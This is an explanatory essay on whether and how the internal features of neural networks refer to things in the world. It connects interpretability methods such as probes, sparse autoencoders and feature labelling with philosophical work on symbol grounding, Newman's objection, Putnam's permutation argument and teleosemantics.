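# Grounding AI concepts in the world and in the concepts a system already uses

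## What it means for a model to have a concept

A trained neural network sorts its inputs. For example, an image model computes different things for photographs of fur and photographs of brick. The model learns most of these distinctions during training. A model's concept is a way of sorting inputs that the model encodes in its internal states and uses to produce its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks work internally, tries to find and name these concepts.

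Suppose a researcher finds a quantity inside an image model that is high for pictures of dogs and close to zero for nearly everything else. She looks at the fifty pictures where it is highest, finds a dog in each, and names the quantity "dog". The name may be right, but pictures of dogs also often share fur, four legs, collars, lawns, and a low camera angle. A quantity that tracked only the combination of fur and a collar could have produced the same fifty pictures.

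*Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes an odder, real example of such a quantity, named "dog", in a model trained on images together with text. The images that raise it most include realistic photographs, abstract logos and pictures of written text, which look very different. It may stand for dogs, however shown, or for whatever people tend to caption with the word "dog". What evidence would show which of these names is right?

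### From activations to names

A network processes an image in layers, and a list of numbers it computes at one layer is called an activation. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines a version of DINOv2, an image model that learned from unlabelled pictures. This version computes 261 activations per image at each layer, and each activation holds 768 numbers. Most of the activations each correspond to one small patch of the image.

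A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers treat as carrying one concept. A unit is a single entry in the list of activations, and a direction is a fixed weighted mix of entries. Many researchers prefer directions because single units often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) summarises this explanation, which is called superposition.

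The word "feature" causes some confusion because researchers use it both for a quantity inside a model and for the thing in the picture, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to keep the two apart, as philosophers do by calling the inner item the vehicle and the thing it represents the content. In the image model, the quantity is the vehicle and dogs are its content, if the quantity's name is right.

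One of the two common ways to find features is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen property off the activations. For example, someone collects pictures with and without dogs, and the probe learns a weight for each activation and a threshold for the weighted sum. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it does not show that the model depends on it. Even the claim that the information is present needs care, because a flexible enough probe can recover any property that is computable from the input, so its success may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network encodes. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the standard precaution, due to Hewitt and Liang, of also training the same probe on randomised labels and measuring how much better it does on the real ones.

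A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list of properties. It is a second network, which rewrites each activation *a* as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned list:

*a* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a direction, each *z* is the strength of that direction for a given input, and nearly all the *z*'s are zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the activation accurately, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps the number of active features small. Fel and colleagues used a list of 32,000 directions, with eight active per patch. The procedure uses no human categories, such as "dog". *Math for AI safety* (2026) raises the worry that the autoencoder might impose new coordinates that make the activations easier to describe, instead of recovering the features the network uses. Theorems rule this out when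 the active features are few and well spread across inputs, but in real networks features tend to occur together, so the theorems do not apply.

Naming a feature, or giving it a label, is the last step. Researchers usually do this as the researcher did for "dog", by looking at the inputs on which the feature is strongest and writing down what those inputs share. Language models now do much of this work. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gave GPT-5.5 the 25 training images that activated each feature most and asked for a short description of the common theme. Such a label describes when the feature is active. To learn whether the model also uses the feature, researchers turn to steering, which *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes as holding the feature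 at a large value while the model runs.

### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how meaning could belong to a symbolic AI system itself. Such a system combines tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. A person can read the tokens as standing for horses or chess moves, and that reading may fit everything the system does, but it comes from the person. Harnad called this meaning "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads.

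Harnad offered a comparison in two versions. In the easier one, someone has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. She looks up one string of characters, finds only other strings, and never reaches the meaning of any of them. Harnad thought this was difficult but not hopeless. People who decipher ancient scripts do something very similar, and they manage it because they already have a first language and knowledge of the world. In the harder version, which resembles the situation of a purely symbolic program, the learner has no first language. Harnad thought this was impossible.

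Harnad proposed grounding some symbols in perception. The system needs a detector that recognises horses from their projections on the senses, by keeping only the properties that distinguish horses from things they might be confused with. The name "horse" is attached to the detector's output, and "stripes" gets its own detector. "Zebra" can then be defined as "horse" plus "stripes", so somebody who had never seen a zebra could recognise the first one they met. He suggested neural networks as the mechanism for learning the detectors. The connection between a representation and the thing in the world it is about is now called referential grounding.

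The dog feature looks like a fair example of what Harnad had in mind, since photographs of actual dogs helped to shape it. But he would not have granted that it means "dog". On his account, a set of named detectors is "an inert taxonomy". The detectors pick out classes of objects, but their names don't mean anything until they can combine into statements about which things belong to which categories. The researcher's label doesn't supply that ability to combine either, because it exists only in her notes, and deleting it would not change how the network runs.

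### Two ways of saying what a concept means

The zebra example shows the two ways people ordinarily explain a concept. "Horse" gets its meaning from a connection to certain animals, while "zebra" gets its meaning from concepts the learner already has. Explaining a concept through other concepts is quick and doesn't require showing the learner a zebra, but it carries over any errors in those concepts. For example, a child who learned "horse" by looking at donkeys will expect a zebra to look like a striped donkey.

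The two ways have become the two sides of a dispute over language models, which learn mainly from text. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) trace the dispute to Harnad's dictionary. Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning arises from the relations among a system's internal states, so a model trained on text can capture important parts of meaning. Bisk and colleagues hold that utterances get their meaning from shared experience of the world, which text alone does not provide.

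Naming a feature belongs mostly to the second way of explaining. A researcher who labels a feature "dog" relies on a concept her readers already have, and the method helps little when they have no such concept. *Sparse CLIP*, for example, names each feature with whichever of 98,619 vocabulary words activate it most. It named one feature as a mixture of "dog rose" and "rose hips", a plant and its fruit. The model may well have a single concept for which the vocabulary has two entries.

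### What a state is about, and how anyone could tell

Asking whether "dog" is the right name for the feature raises two questions. The first is what makes the feature about dogs, if it is. Williams and colleagues ask the same thing about cats, namely what makes a representation represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers have proposed several kinds of answer, based on what causes the representation, what it does, how it arose, or how it relates to other representations. The second question is how a person could find out from evidence what the feature is about.

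A sign can refer to something even when nobody alive can say what it refers to. By some time in the fifth century nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs any longer, and Champollion announced his decipherment in 1822. The ringed signs on the Rosetta Stone named King Ptolemy throughout those fourteen hundred years, so Champollion discovered what they already referred to.

A follower of Harnad could object that the inscription is a poor guide to neural networks, because its reference came from the priests who wrote it and a network has no such author. Animal calls are a better example because they have no such author either. In the field studies that Xie and Alanwar review, vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and monkeys that hear recordings of these calls climb, look up or scan the ground, respectively. The calls, and whatever brain states lie behind them,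 worked this way long before zoologists studied them. The playback experiments gave people evidence about what the calls concern, but left open whether the leopard call stands for leopards or for any danger that makes climbing a good idea.

Something similar may be true of many features. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026), which studied image models on birds, cars and other subjects, reports that many features are hard for people to describe. One of them might track a difference in plumage that birdwatchers have no word for, so the lack of a name is not evidence that a feature represents nothing.

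A persuasive name is not good evidence that a feature stands for something in particular, either. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) picked random units in a language model and had two annotators look for a pattern in the ten sentences that activated each unit most. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the units, compared with 82% of random directions and 14% of randomly drawn sets of sentences. The researchers attribute this partly to the model placing similar sentences near one another, so that the far end of almost any direction holds a cluster of related sentences.

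Harnad came close to treating what fixes a symbol's meaning and how to test for it as a single question. He proposed that a system's symbols have their meanings fixed if the system can discriminate, identify and describe the things they refer to, and the same abilities serve as the test. This simplicity is attractive, but whoever runs the test must already be able to tell, say, a dog from a fox. Whether this makes every such test circular is a separate question.

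### How a wrong name survives

The distinction matters in practice because every check of a feature's name compares the feature with a classification that comes from a person, an instrument or another model. A wrong name passes every check that shares its mistake. Suppose every dog in a collection of pictures stands on grass, no other picture shows grass, and the feature responds to the grass. Held-out pictures from the same collection will confirm the name "dog". So will a second annotator and a language model, if they look at the same pictures, and a probe trained on the collection's labels will agree closely with the feature. These four checks provide about as much evidence as one, because they all rely on pictures in which dogs and grass always appear together. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*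 that a feature can match an annotated attribute through background cues or other attributes that usually accompany it, without encoding the attribute itself.

The standard may also be too coarse to reveal the mistake. Fel and colleagues found features in DINOv2 that matter a great deal for recognising rabbits, foxes and cats but are active everywhere in the picture except on the animal. The activity vanishes when the animal is removed. Checking such a feature against a list of which pictures contain cats would wrongly confirm the name "cat", while looking at where in the picture it is active would wrongly suggest "background". Gu and colleagues show two features that are active on nearly the same images and regions, although one follows the presence of a pattern and the other its density. Descriptions written from the images that activate a feature most miss much of this detail. When GPT-5.6-Terra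 had only such a description to judge which of two similar bird photographs activated a feature more, it was right 59 to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Testing a unit on different data can show that the name given to it is wrong. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study, neuron 221 appeared to be about song titles when they used questions from the website Quora, and about dated historical events when they used sentences from Wikipedia. With sentences from novels, the top examples were of people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each dataset alone would have supported a different name, with no sign that the name was wrong.

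In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) named 123 units of a scene-recognition model twice, using the same automatic method with two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Sixty of the units received very different names. Neuron 239, for example, was "pool-table" according to ADE20k and "horse" according to Pascal. When they tested the name from one collection on the other, it usually scored below the method's own threshold, which suggests that most of these units do not respond to both concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the names differ because the collections contain different things. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. A researcher who had only Pascal would have named neuron 239 "horse" and seen no reason to doubt it. Adding the second collection revealed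 the conflict, but its labels also came from people looking at photographs, so a mistake common to both collections would have gone unnoticed.

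## Can relations among concepts fix what they refer to?

Relations among concepts are often enough to match one set of concepts with another, but they can't by themselves connect either set to the world. Suppose a researcher had a complete record of how a model's concepts relate to one another, including which are active together and how close their directions lie, but had never seen any of the model's inputs. She might be able to work out which concept is the one for dogs by matching the model's concepts with a set she already understood, but the relations alone couldn't be what makes that concept about dogs.

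### The conceptual role view

On the conceptual role view, a concept's meaning lies largely in its links to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend this view with the example of a postage stamp. Everyone can picture a typical stamp, but a stamp could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and some real ones are only barcodes. Nobody learned the concept by going through all these cases. People would call each of them a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The concept also changes when related concepts change. When credit cards were introduced, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

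Some concepts have no referent. "Aphid-sized accordion" makes sense although none exist, and so does "perpetual motion machine", although none could exist. Most people who use the equation *f* = *ma* can't say much about what force and mass ultimately are, yet the equation means something to them. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that reference is one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others.

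They think language models can learn such roles because people's concepts shaped the text the models learn from. They compare this to building a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which works because gravity produced the movement. A model that has learned that people put stamps on letters to send them has part of the concept, even if it has never processed a picture of a stamp.

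Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued the opposite with a story about an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people. If the octopus had to find a coconut, knowing how to use the word "coconut" would not help. Piantadosi and Hill reply that the octopus lacks only some parts of the concept's role, such as what a coconut looks like. People who didn't know that water is H₂O couldn't have identified it by its chemistry either, but they still meant something by "water".

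This is a good reply about meaning, but a weaker one about reference. Piantadosi and Hill also hold that the right relationships let someone determine what a concept refers to. This is true in the stamp example, because anyone who knows what letters and payments are could recognise a glass stamp. But the example doesn't show whether that person could still recognise one if "letter" and "payment" also got their meaning only from other concepts.

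### How few words a dictionary needs from outside

Researchers can use dictionaries to measure how much a learner can work out from links between words. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues asked how many words someone must already know to learn all the rest from definitions. The colleagues included Harnad, who had imagined a learner with only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary.

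They drew an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define, ignoring grammar and word order and using only the first meaning of each word. A learner can learn a word once she knows all the words in its definition, and can then use it to learn others. She gets stuck only where unknown words define one another in a circle, as when "large" means "big" and "big" means "large". A starting vocabulary is therefore enough for learning the rest exactly when it includes at least one word from every circle.

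The researchers first deleted the words that don't help to define any other word, and repeated this until there were none left to delete. The remaining words, which they call the kernel, can define all the others. The kernel is larger than it needs to be, because it contains every word in each circle of definitions, and one word from a circle may be enough. Finding the smallest sufficient vocabulary is computationally hard. The researchers found it for the Cambridge and Longman learners' dictionaries, and after several days of computing they found nearly minimal vocabularies for Webster and WordNet.

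| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest defining set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (9%) | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (8%) | 452 |
| Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12%) | 1,396 (approximate) |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (12%) | 1,094 (approximate) |

So in principle a learner could get more than 98% of the words from definitions, which supports the idea that relations carry a great deal of meaning. But the learner must get at least some words another way. These dictionaries define every word using other words in the same dictionary, so anyone who keeps looking up the defining words will eventually return to a word they have already looked up.

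The method doesn't guarantee that the learner could pick up the few hundred starting words by looking at things. Each dictionary has a huge number of smallest vocabularies, and the ones that Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues examined combine fairly concrete words with rather abstract words that are very common and that children learn early.

A defender of the conceptual role view could object that this learner is needlessly limited because she takes one definition at a time. If she compared the whole network of definitions with a network she already understood, she might work out what the circularly defined words mean without being given any starting words. Whether this works depends on the structure of the network.

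### When a structure has only one match

If four towns lie along a straight road at kilometres 0, 1, 4 and 6, the distances between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 kilometres, and each occurs once. On a map that shows the towns as unnamed dots, there are 24 ways to assign the four names, but only one preserves all the distances, so the distances alone identify every town. The two dots that are 1 kilometre apart must be the first and second towns, and whichever of them is also 6 kilometres from another dot is the first. The dot at the other end of those 6 kilometres is the fourth town, and the remaining dot is the third.

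If the towns are at the corners of a square, the method fails. The first town's name can go on any of the four corners, and the name of a neighbouring town can go on either adjacent corner. The distances then determine where the other two names go, so 4 × 2 = 8 assignments fit equally well. If a local tells us the name of the town at one corner, two assignments remain, and if she names the towns at two adjacent corners, only one does.

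The towns on the road raise a different problem. The notes C, C♯, E and F♯ lie 0, 1, 4 and 6 semitones above C, so the intervals between them form the same pattern as the distances between the towns. The notes D, D♯, F♯ and G♯ form it too. Someone who finds a diagram of four dots, with a number for each of the six pairs, can match it perfectly to the towns or to either group of notes, and in each case there is only one way to do so. But the diagram doesn't show whether it represents the towns or the notes.

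Once somebody has chosen two structures, we can therefore align them completely without having begun to find out what either one describes.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman showed that the second problem goes far beyond a few musical coincidences. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, which is the pattern of relations among things, and nothing about what the things or the relations are like. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, used an example to explain sameness of structure. Four people who each know exactly two of the others have the same structure as four dots on a circle with lines between neighbours, although knowing someone is nothing like a line on paper. His objection to Russell runs as follows.

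1. If we know only the structure of the world, our knowledge has the form "there is some relation that arranges the things in the world in pattern *W*".
2. In Russell's logic, any set of pairs of things counts as a relation, however arbitrary the pairs are.
3. Take any collection that has as many members as *W* has positions, and assign each member to a position in whatever order you like. Then define a relation that holds between two members whenever *W* links their positions.
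4. This relation arranges the collection in pattern *W*.
5. The statement in step 1 is therefore true of every collection of the right size, and someone who knows only that statement knows only how many things there are.

Newman argued that Russell could not avoid the problem by requiring real relations instead of made-up ones like the relation in step 3, because real relations are just as easy to find. For example, once the things have names, "has a name from a different alphabet" is a real though trivial relation, and we can make it hold between whichever things we like by choosing their names. He concluded that Russell would have to admit that we know at least one relation directly, such as two events happening next to each other.

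Philosophers still disagree about how serious Newman's objection is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), Demopoulos and Friedman extended the argument to scientific theories. If the theoretical terms get their meaning only from the theory's structure, the theory is true whenever its observable predictions are true and the world contains enough things. Melia and Saatsi responded by counting only natural or causally significant relations. Demopoulos objected that theories can also make significant claims about relations that are not natural. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, defends Russell more directly and argues that Newman never established that knowledge of structure is uninformative.

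*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two ways of understanding "knowing the structure", which may explain part of the disagreement. If we know only that some relations or other satisfy the theory, we know no more than how many objects there are. Knowing which particular structure the objects have is far from trivial, although it still doesn't include knowing which objects they are.

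Newman thought that statements about structure are important when they concern "a given, definite, relation". The distance between two activations is a relation of this kind, because a researcher can measure it. If she finds that two models have the same pattern of distances, she has made a real discovery. Newman's objection applies only if she goes on to claim that the pattern alone makes one point stand for dogs and another for cats.

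### Putnam's cats and cherries

Hilary Putnam later made a similar argument about words. Suppose that an interpretation of our language only has to make our sentences come out true. An interpretation assigns a thing to each name, a set of things to each general word such as "dog", and a set of pairs to each relation word such as "chases". Start with the ordinary interpretation and reshuffle all the things in the world in any way, so that each thing has a replacement. Now let every name refer to the replacement of its old referent, and make the same replacements in the sets assigned to general words and relation words.

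"Rex is a dog" is true under the ordinary interpretation because Rex is one of the dogs, and true under the reshuffled one because Rex's replacement is one of the dogs' replacements. The same holds for "Rex chases Tom" and every other sentence, so all truth values stay the same and every inference that worked before still works. If truth is the only requirement, nothing favours the ordinary interpretation over the reshuffled one.

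The best-known version appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001). Putnam defined "cat\*" and "mat\*" so that, as things actually are, cherries are cats\* and trees are mats\*, yet "A cat is on a mat" and "A cat\* is on a mat\*" have the same truth value in every possible world. Someone who took "cat" to refer to cherries and "mat" to trees would therefore not disagree with anyone about whether a cat is on a mat. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains that Putnam used the threat that reference is indeterminate against metaphysical realism, the view that the world is as it is independently of how anyone takes it to be. He did not believe that our words are this indeterminate.

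The argument also applies to a model's concepts if the relations among them are our only evidence of what they refer to. If we swapped what the concepts stand for without changing the network, every activation, distance and output would stay the same, so we couldn't tell from the relations which assignment is right.

### Lewis's reply

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credited Newman with anticipating the argument. Lewis agreed that descriptions can fix what new words refer to. A detective can introduce "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders, and if she suspects a couple, she can introduce "Jack" and "Jill" together by describing what each did and how they are related. This works because the rest of her language already refers to things. If we try to introduce all words at once in this way, almost any consistent theory will be true of almost any world. Lewis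 rejected this conclusion as incredible and inferred that something besides description must constrain reference.

Putnam had an answer to every such proposal. If a philosopher said that "cat" must refer to whatever stands in the right causal relation to our use of the word, Putnam would reply that this is just one more sentence in our theory, and that we can reinterpret "causal relation" along with everything else. Lewis replied that the constraint requires the interpretation itself to respect the causes, not that a sentence about causes come out true. Reinterpreting "causal relation" therefore doesn't satisfy the constraint.

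Lewis himself favoured a constraint on what words can refer to. Most collections are jumbles, such as the one made up of the coffee in his cup, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A small minority follow real similarities and differences in nature, and Lewis held that these are more eligible to be meant. Eligibility comes in degrees, with the class of silver things more eligible than the class of metal things, which is more eligible than the class of green things. The correct interpretation best balances making our theory true against choosing eligible referents, so "cat" refers to cats, not cats\*.

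van Fraassen (1997), in his own *Putnam's Paradox*, points out the price of this solution, which is that one must believe nature itself divides classes into natural and arbitrary ones. Putnam called such talk "spooky". Some doubt that even Lewis was committed to it, and *Lewis on magnetism* argues that it was never his considered view of how words get their meaning.

Eligibility helps someone naming a feature to rule out absurd candidates, such as a mixture of dogs and cherries, but it leaves many of the troublesome ones. Lewis admitted that rabbits are only a little more eligible, if at all, than undetached rabbit parts, and the two groups of notes in the earlier example seem equally eligible. A network may also have learned a concept that follows no natural boundary, for example because dogs and grass always appeared together in its training pictures. Lewis's account allows for poor referents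 when there is good reason to choose them, but here the reason would have to come from how the network responds to pictures.

Eligibility is a fact about dogs and cherries, not a relation among concepts. Lewis therefore keeps reference determinate by giving up the claim that relations among concepts are enough to fix it. Accounts that appeal to a concept's causes or history do the same.

Part of the conceptual role view may survive if we add eligibility to it. Four dots match both towns and notes, but a network of thousands of concepts with very uneven connections might match only one set of natural relations in the world. We would need experiments to find out how uneven the networks of trained models are.

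### Matching concepts without a dictionary

Many of the experiments use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, images or other items so that similar items get similar lists. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Lample and colleagues, who aligned the word embeddings of different languages well enough to translate between them. Lample's team gave the system no pairs of words with the same meaning, so it could use only the pattern of relations within each language.

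Matching words to pictures is a harder test, because the two kinds of data look very different. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews several attempts. Schnaus and colleagues compared the similarities among categories in a vision model with those among words in a language model, and looked for the assignment of words to categories that best aligned the two patterns. With ten categories they could check all 3.6 million assignments, and in the best case they matched every category correctly. They then built a classifier that used no labelled pictures. It was right 51.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, where guessing would give 10%. Some of its mistakes may arise because pairs such as cats and dogs, or cars and trucks, occupy similar places in the network of similarities, a little like the corners of the square.

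Aho and colleagues studied how a learner can use word–image matches it already knows to work out new ones. They gave a simulated learner some matched pairs, then two new words and two new images. The learner chose the pairing that best preserved the similarities to the concepts it knew. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better when it had acquired the known concepts in roughly the order children do than when it had acquired them in a random order.

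Some of the evidence is weaker. He and colleagues compared word embeddings with the electrical brain responses of people listening to stories, and found average correlations of 0.057 and 0.086 for two kinds of embedding, far too low to identify words. Many other studies use known pairs to learn a mapping from one set of embeddings to the other. Success is less surprising in these studies because the researchers have supplied some of the answers.

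The experiments by Lample and Schnaus suggest that real networks of concepts are uneven enough to be matched largely by their relations alone. They don't overturn Newman's objection, because in each case one side already had a connection to something outside the match. The vision model's categories came from photographs of dogs and trucks, and blind matching passed that connection on to the words. If both sides had been texts in languages that nobody could read, a perfect match would have paired their words without connecting them to anything outside the texts.

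### What text preserves of the senses

Colour is a good test of how much a system can learn about perception from words alone. Piantadosi and Hill report that Abdou and colleagues found a model trained only on text recovers the main geometry of colour space, and that Patel and Pavlick found language models can match their concepts to real ones after seeing a few examples. The examples matter because a circle of evenly spaced hues could be rotated or flipped without changing any of the distances in it. A learner who knew only the distances might get every relation between red, green and blue right and still not know which of them is the colour of a ripe tomato.

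Studies reviewed by Xie and Alanwar found that people born blind, who learn about animals' appearance from language, agree with sighted people on most aspects of it but not on colour. Xie and Alanwar conclude that text contains the relations among words, while perceptual content has to come from the senses. The evidence fits this, but the agreement on other aspects of appearance also suggests that people put much of what they see into words. Piantadosi and Hill accept that something is lost without perception, and note that models trained on images as well as text match human judgements better than models trained on text alone.

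### What agreement between models is evidence of

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that different models converge on a single way of representing the world. One finding in its favour, which Xie and Alanwar also mention, is that vision and language models measure the distances between items more similarly as they get larger. If the models learned independently, the obvious explanation is that they are all picking up the structure of the same world.

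Ramidi and Scharp accept that the shared structure exists but deny that it reveals a fundamental level of reality. They suggest it might come instead from the methods that produce embeddings, the way human brains process information, or the environments that people on Earth happen to live in.

Shared methods can't be the whole explanation. Cichy and colleagues recorded brain activity while people looked at 92 pictures of objects, and compared it with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques shown the same pictures. The patterns of similarity among the objects were correlated across the two species, though no embedding algorithm had shaped either brain. But people and macaques are both primates and saw the same pictures, so this experiment doesn't rule out the other two explanations.

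A more serious worry is that models may sort objects as people do because they learned from human descriptions of those objects. Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgements about which of several objects is the odd one out. The judgements covered 1,854 objects and came from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, which also processes images. The dimensions behind the judgements were similar in all three, but both models had learned from what people write.

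Learning from people is still a form of contact with the world, since people write about dogs partly because they have met some. But it also passes on people's mistakes. Two models trained on old books that classify whales as fish would both place whales close to cod, and their agreement would be evidence about the books rather than about whales.

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) argues that invariance across contexts is a better criterion of truth than likelihood, the quantity that language models learn to maximise. On this criterion, convergence counts for more the more the contexts differ. The paper proposes applying the idea by having a language model answer a question from several perspectives and keeping what the answers have in common. This can remove errors that depend on a particular perspective but, as the whale example shows, can't be expected to remove errors that the training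 data contains under every perspective.

Better evidence comes from comparisons in which one side does not come from human descriptions. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study of smell in which Kumar and colleagues compared the chemical properties of thousands of substances with the words people use for their odours, such as "citrus" and "woody". A classifier that used only the chemical properties predicted the descriptions with scores of about 0.7 to 0.8, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Shared text can't account for this result, because a molecule's chemical properties don't depend on what anyone has written about it. But the classifier learned from examples that already paired each substance with its description, and those pairings came from people smelling the substances.

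## What could make an internal state refer to something in the world

If relations among a model's concepts can't connect them to the world, something else must. Philosophers have proposed the causes of an internal state, the history of learning that produced it, and the speakers from whom the model got its words. A researcher would look for different evidence under each proposal.

### Five relations called grounding

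In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the lists of numbers that neural networks compute with could be about anything without a person to interpret them. Harnad had asked the same question about symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the debate has been confusing partly because researchers use "grounding" for five different relations.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
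|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and representations of perception or movement | "Football" and a representation of kicking |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | What two speakers take a conversation to be about | Asking someone to rephrase an ambiguous remark |
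| Epistemic | Words and a store of information | MYCIN, an early medical program, looking up symptoms in its list of rules |

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only referential grounding is essential, because the other four kinds connect representations to other representations. A system may link "football" to its own representation of kicking, but that doesn't explain what connects that representation to actual kicks. MYCIN's rules are more symbols, and two speakers can agree on what they mean only if they already mean something. Relational grounding alone can't rule out interpretations that reshuffle which symbols refer to which things. Words like "and" are exceptions, because their meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they allow.

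Harnad could object that this misdescribes his horse detector, which responds to light reflected from real horses. But responding to horses isn't enough either, since smoke responds to fire without having a concept of it.

### Carrying information and being there to carry it

Smoke carries information about fire in the sense that fire causes smoke, so the two tend to occur together. For an internal state to refer to a thing, Coelho Mollo and Millière require it to carry information about that thing in this way, possibly through a long chain of causes. Because almost everything carries information about its causes, they also require the system to use the information.

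This information condition doesn't explain how a representation can be wrong. Smoke from a stage machine, for example, isn't a false statement about a fire. To explain error, the two philosophers borrow the idea of a function from biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts today because the pumping, not the noise, kept their ancestors alive. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that fails to pump is defective even if it thumps.

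Their selection condition applies the same reasoning to internal states. Evolution, learning or training must have preserved the state because it carried the information. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution preserved them because detecting edges helped animals do things like find food. In the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing in which people see the sides of a triangle that nobody drew, these cells respond where there is no edge. They misrepresent the drawing because their function is to signal edges. Philosophers call theories of this kind teleosemantic.

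The two conditions are not very demanding. A PID controller is a feedback device that can hold an oven at a set temperature. In a comment on a later blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Wojciech Kryszak objected that such a controller has internal states that engineers selected for guiding successful behaviour. Defenders of the theory can probably accept this. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that cells in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing anything about them, and they don't claim that a model with states about dogs understands dogs.

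### A cow on a dark night

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a puzzle about horses and cows into a standard test for theories of this kind. Suppose a network learned to sort 500 photographs of horses from 500 of cows, and 20 of the cows were photographed in the dark. One internal state is active for all the horses and for those 20 cows. Does it represent horses, or anything that is either a horse or a cow in the dark?

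"Horse" fits 500 of the 520 photographs that activate the state, or about 96%, while "horse or cow in the dark" fits all of them. If correlation alone determined what the state refers to, the longer description would always be the better one. We could extend the description in the same way to cover any other apparent mistake, so no activation would ever count as a mistake.

Training history gives us a reason to prefer "horse". Training changes a network to reduce its errors. The state helped the network give the right answer for the 500 horses but led it to the wrong one for the 20 cows in the dark, so training kept the state because of the horses. Its function is to carry information about horses, so its response to a cow in the dark is an error.

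This answer depends on how the network was trained. If the person who labelled the photographs had also mistaken the cows in the dark for horses, the state's response to those cows would have helped the network match the labels. The same reasoning would then support interpreting the state as "horse or cow in the dark", or perhaps "what the labeller calls a horse".

Suppose instead that none of the training photographs were taken in the dark. The state's response to dark cows then never helped or hurt the network, and "horse" and "horse or cow in the dark" both fit every photograph that shaped the state. A defender of the theory can say that the state survived because it was active for horses, and that adding "or cow in the dark" explains nothing more about its survival. This reply seems right to me for dark cows, but it doesn't help when two properties always occurred together in training.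 If the dogs always stood on grass, a state that responds to grass would have improved the network's answers just as much as one that responds to dogs.

Philosophers have long argued over a similar case in frogs. Frogs snap at flies, but also at other small dark things that move past them. Ruth Millikan holds that the frog's visual state represents food, because food is what made snapping worthwhile. Karen Neander holds that it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system evolved to respond to that. For the network, Millikan's approach would probably give "dog" and Neander's would give "grass", although both philosophers appeal to the same history.

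In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière set such worries aside as misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. A biologist may be able to explain a frog's behaviour equally well with either description. But someone who reads that a feature means "dog" will expect it to be active for a dog on a sofa, and the feature that responds to grass will not be active there.

### Applying the conditions to trained models

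Language models meet the information condition fairly easily. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because other people have dealt with it and passed on what they learned. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model gets information about the world in the same way, since the people who wrote its training text had contact with the world.

The selection condition is harder to meet. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns only to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Although this task concerns only text, the model may need to track the situation the text describes to do it well. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a model that tracks the situation can predict text while storing less than one that memorises sentences. Training might then preserve internal states because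 they carry information about the situation.

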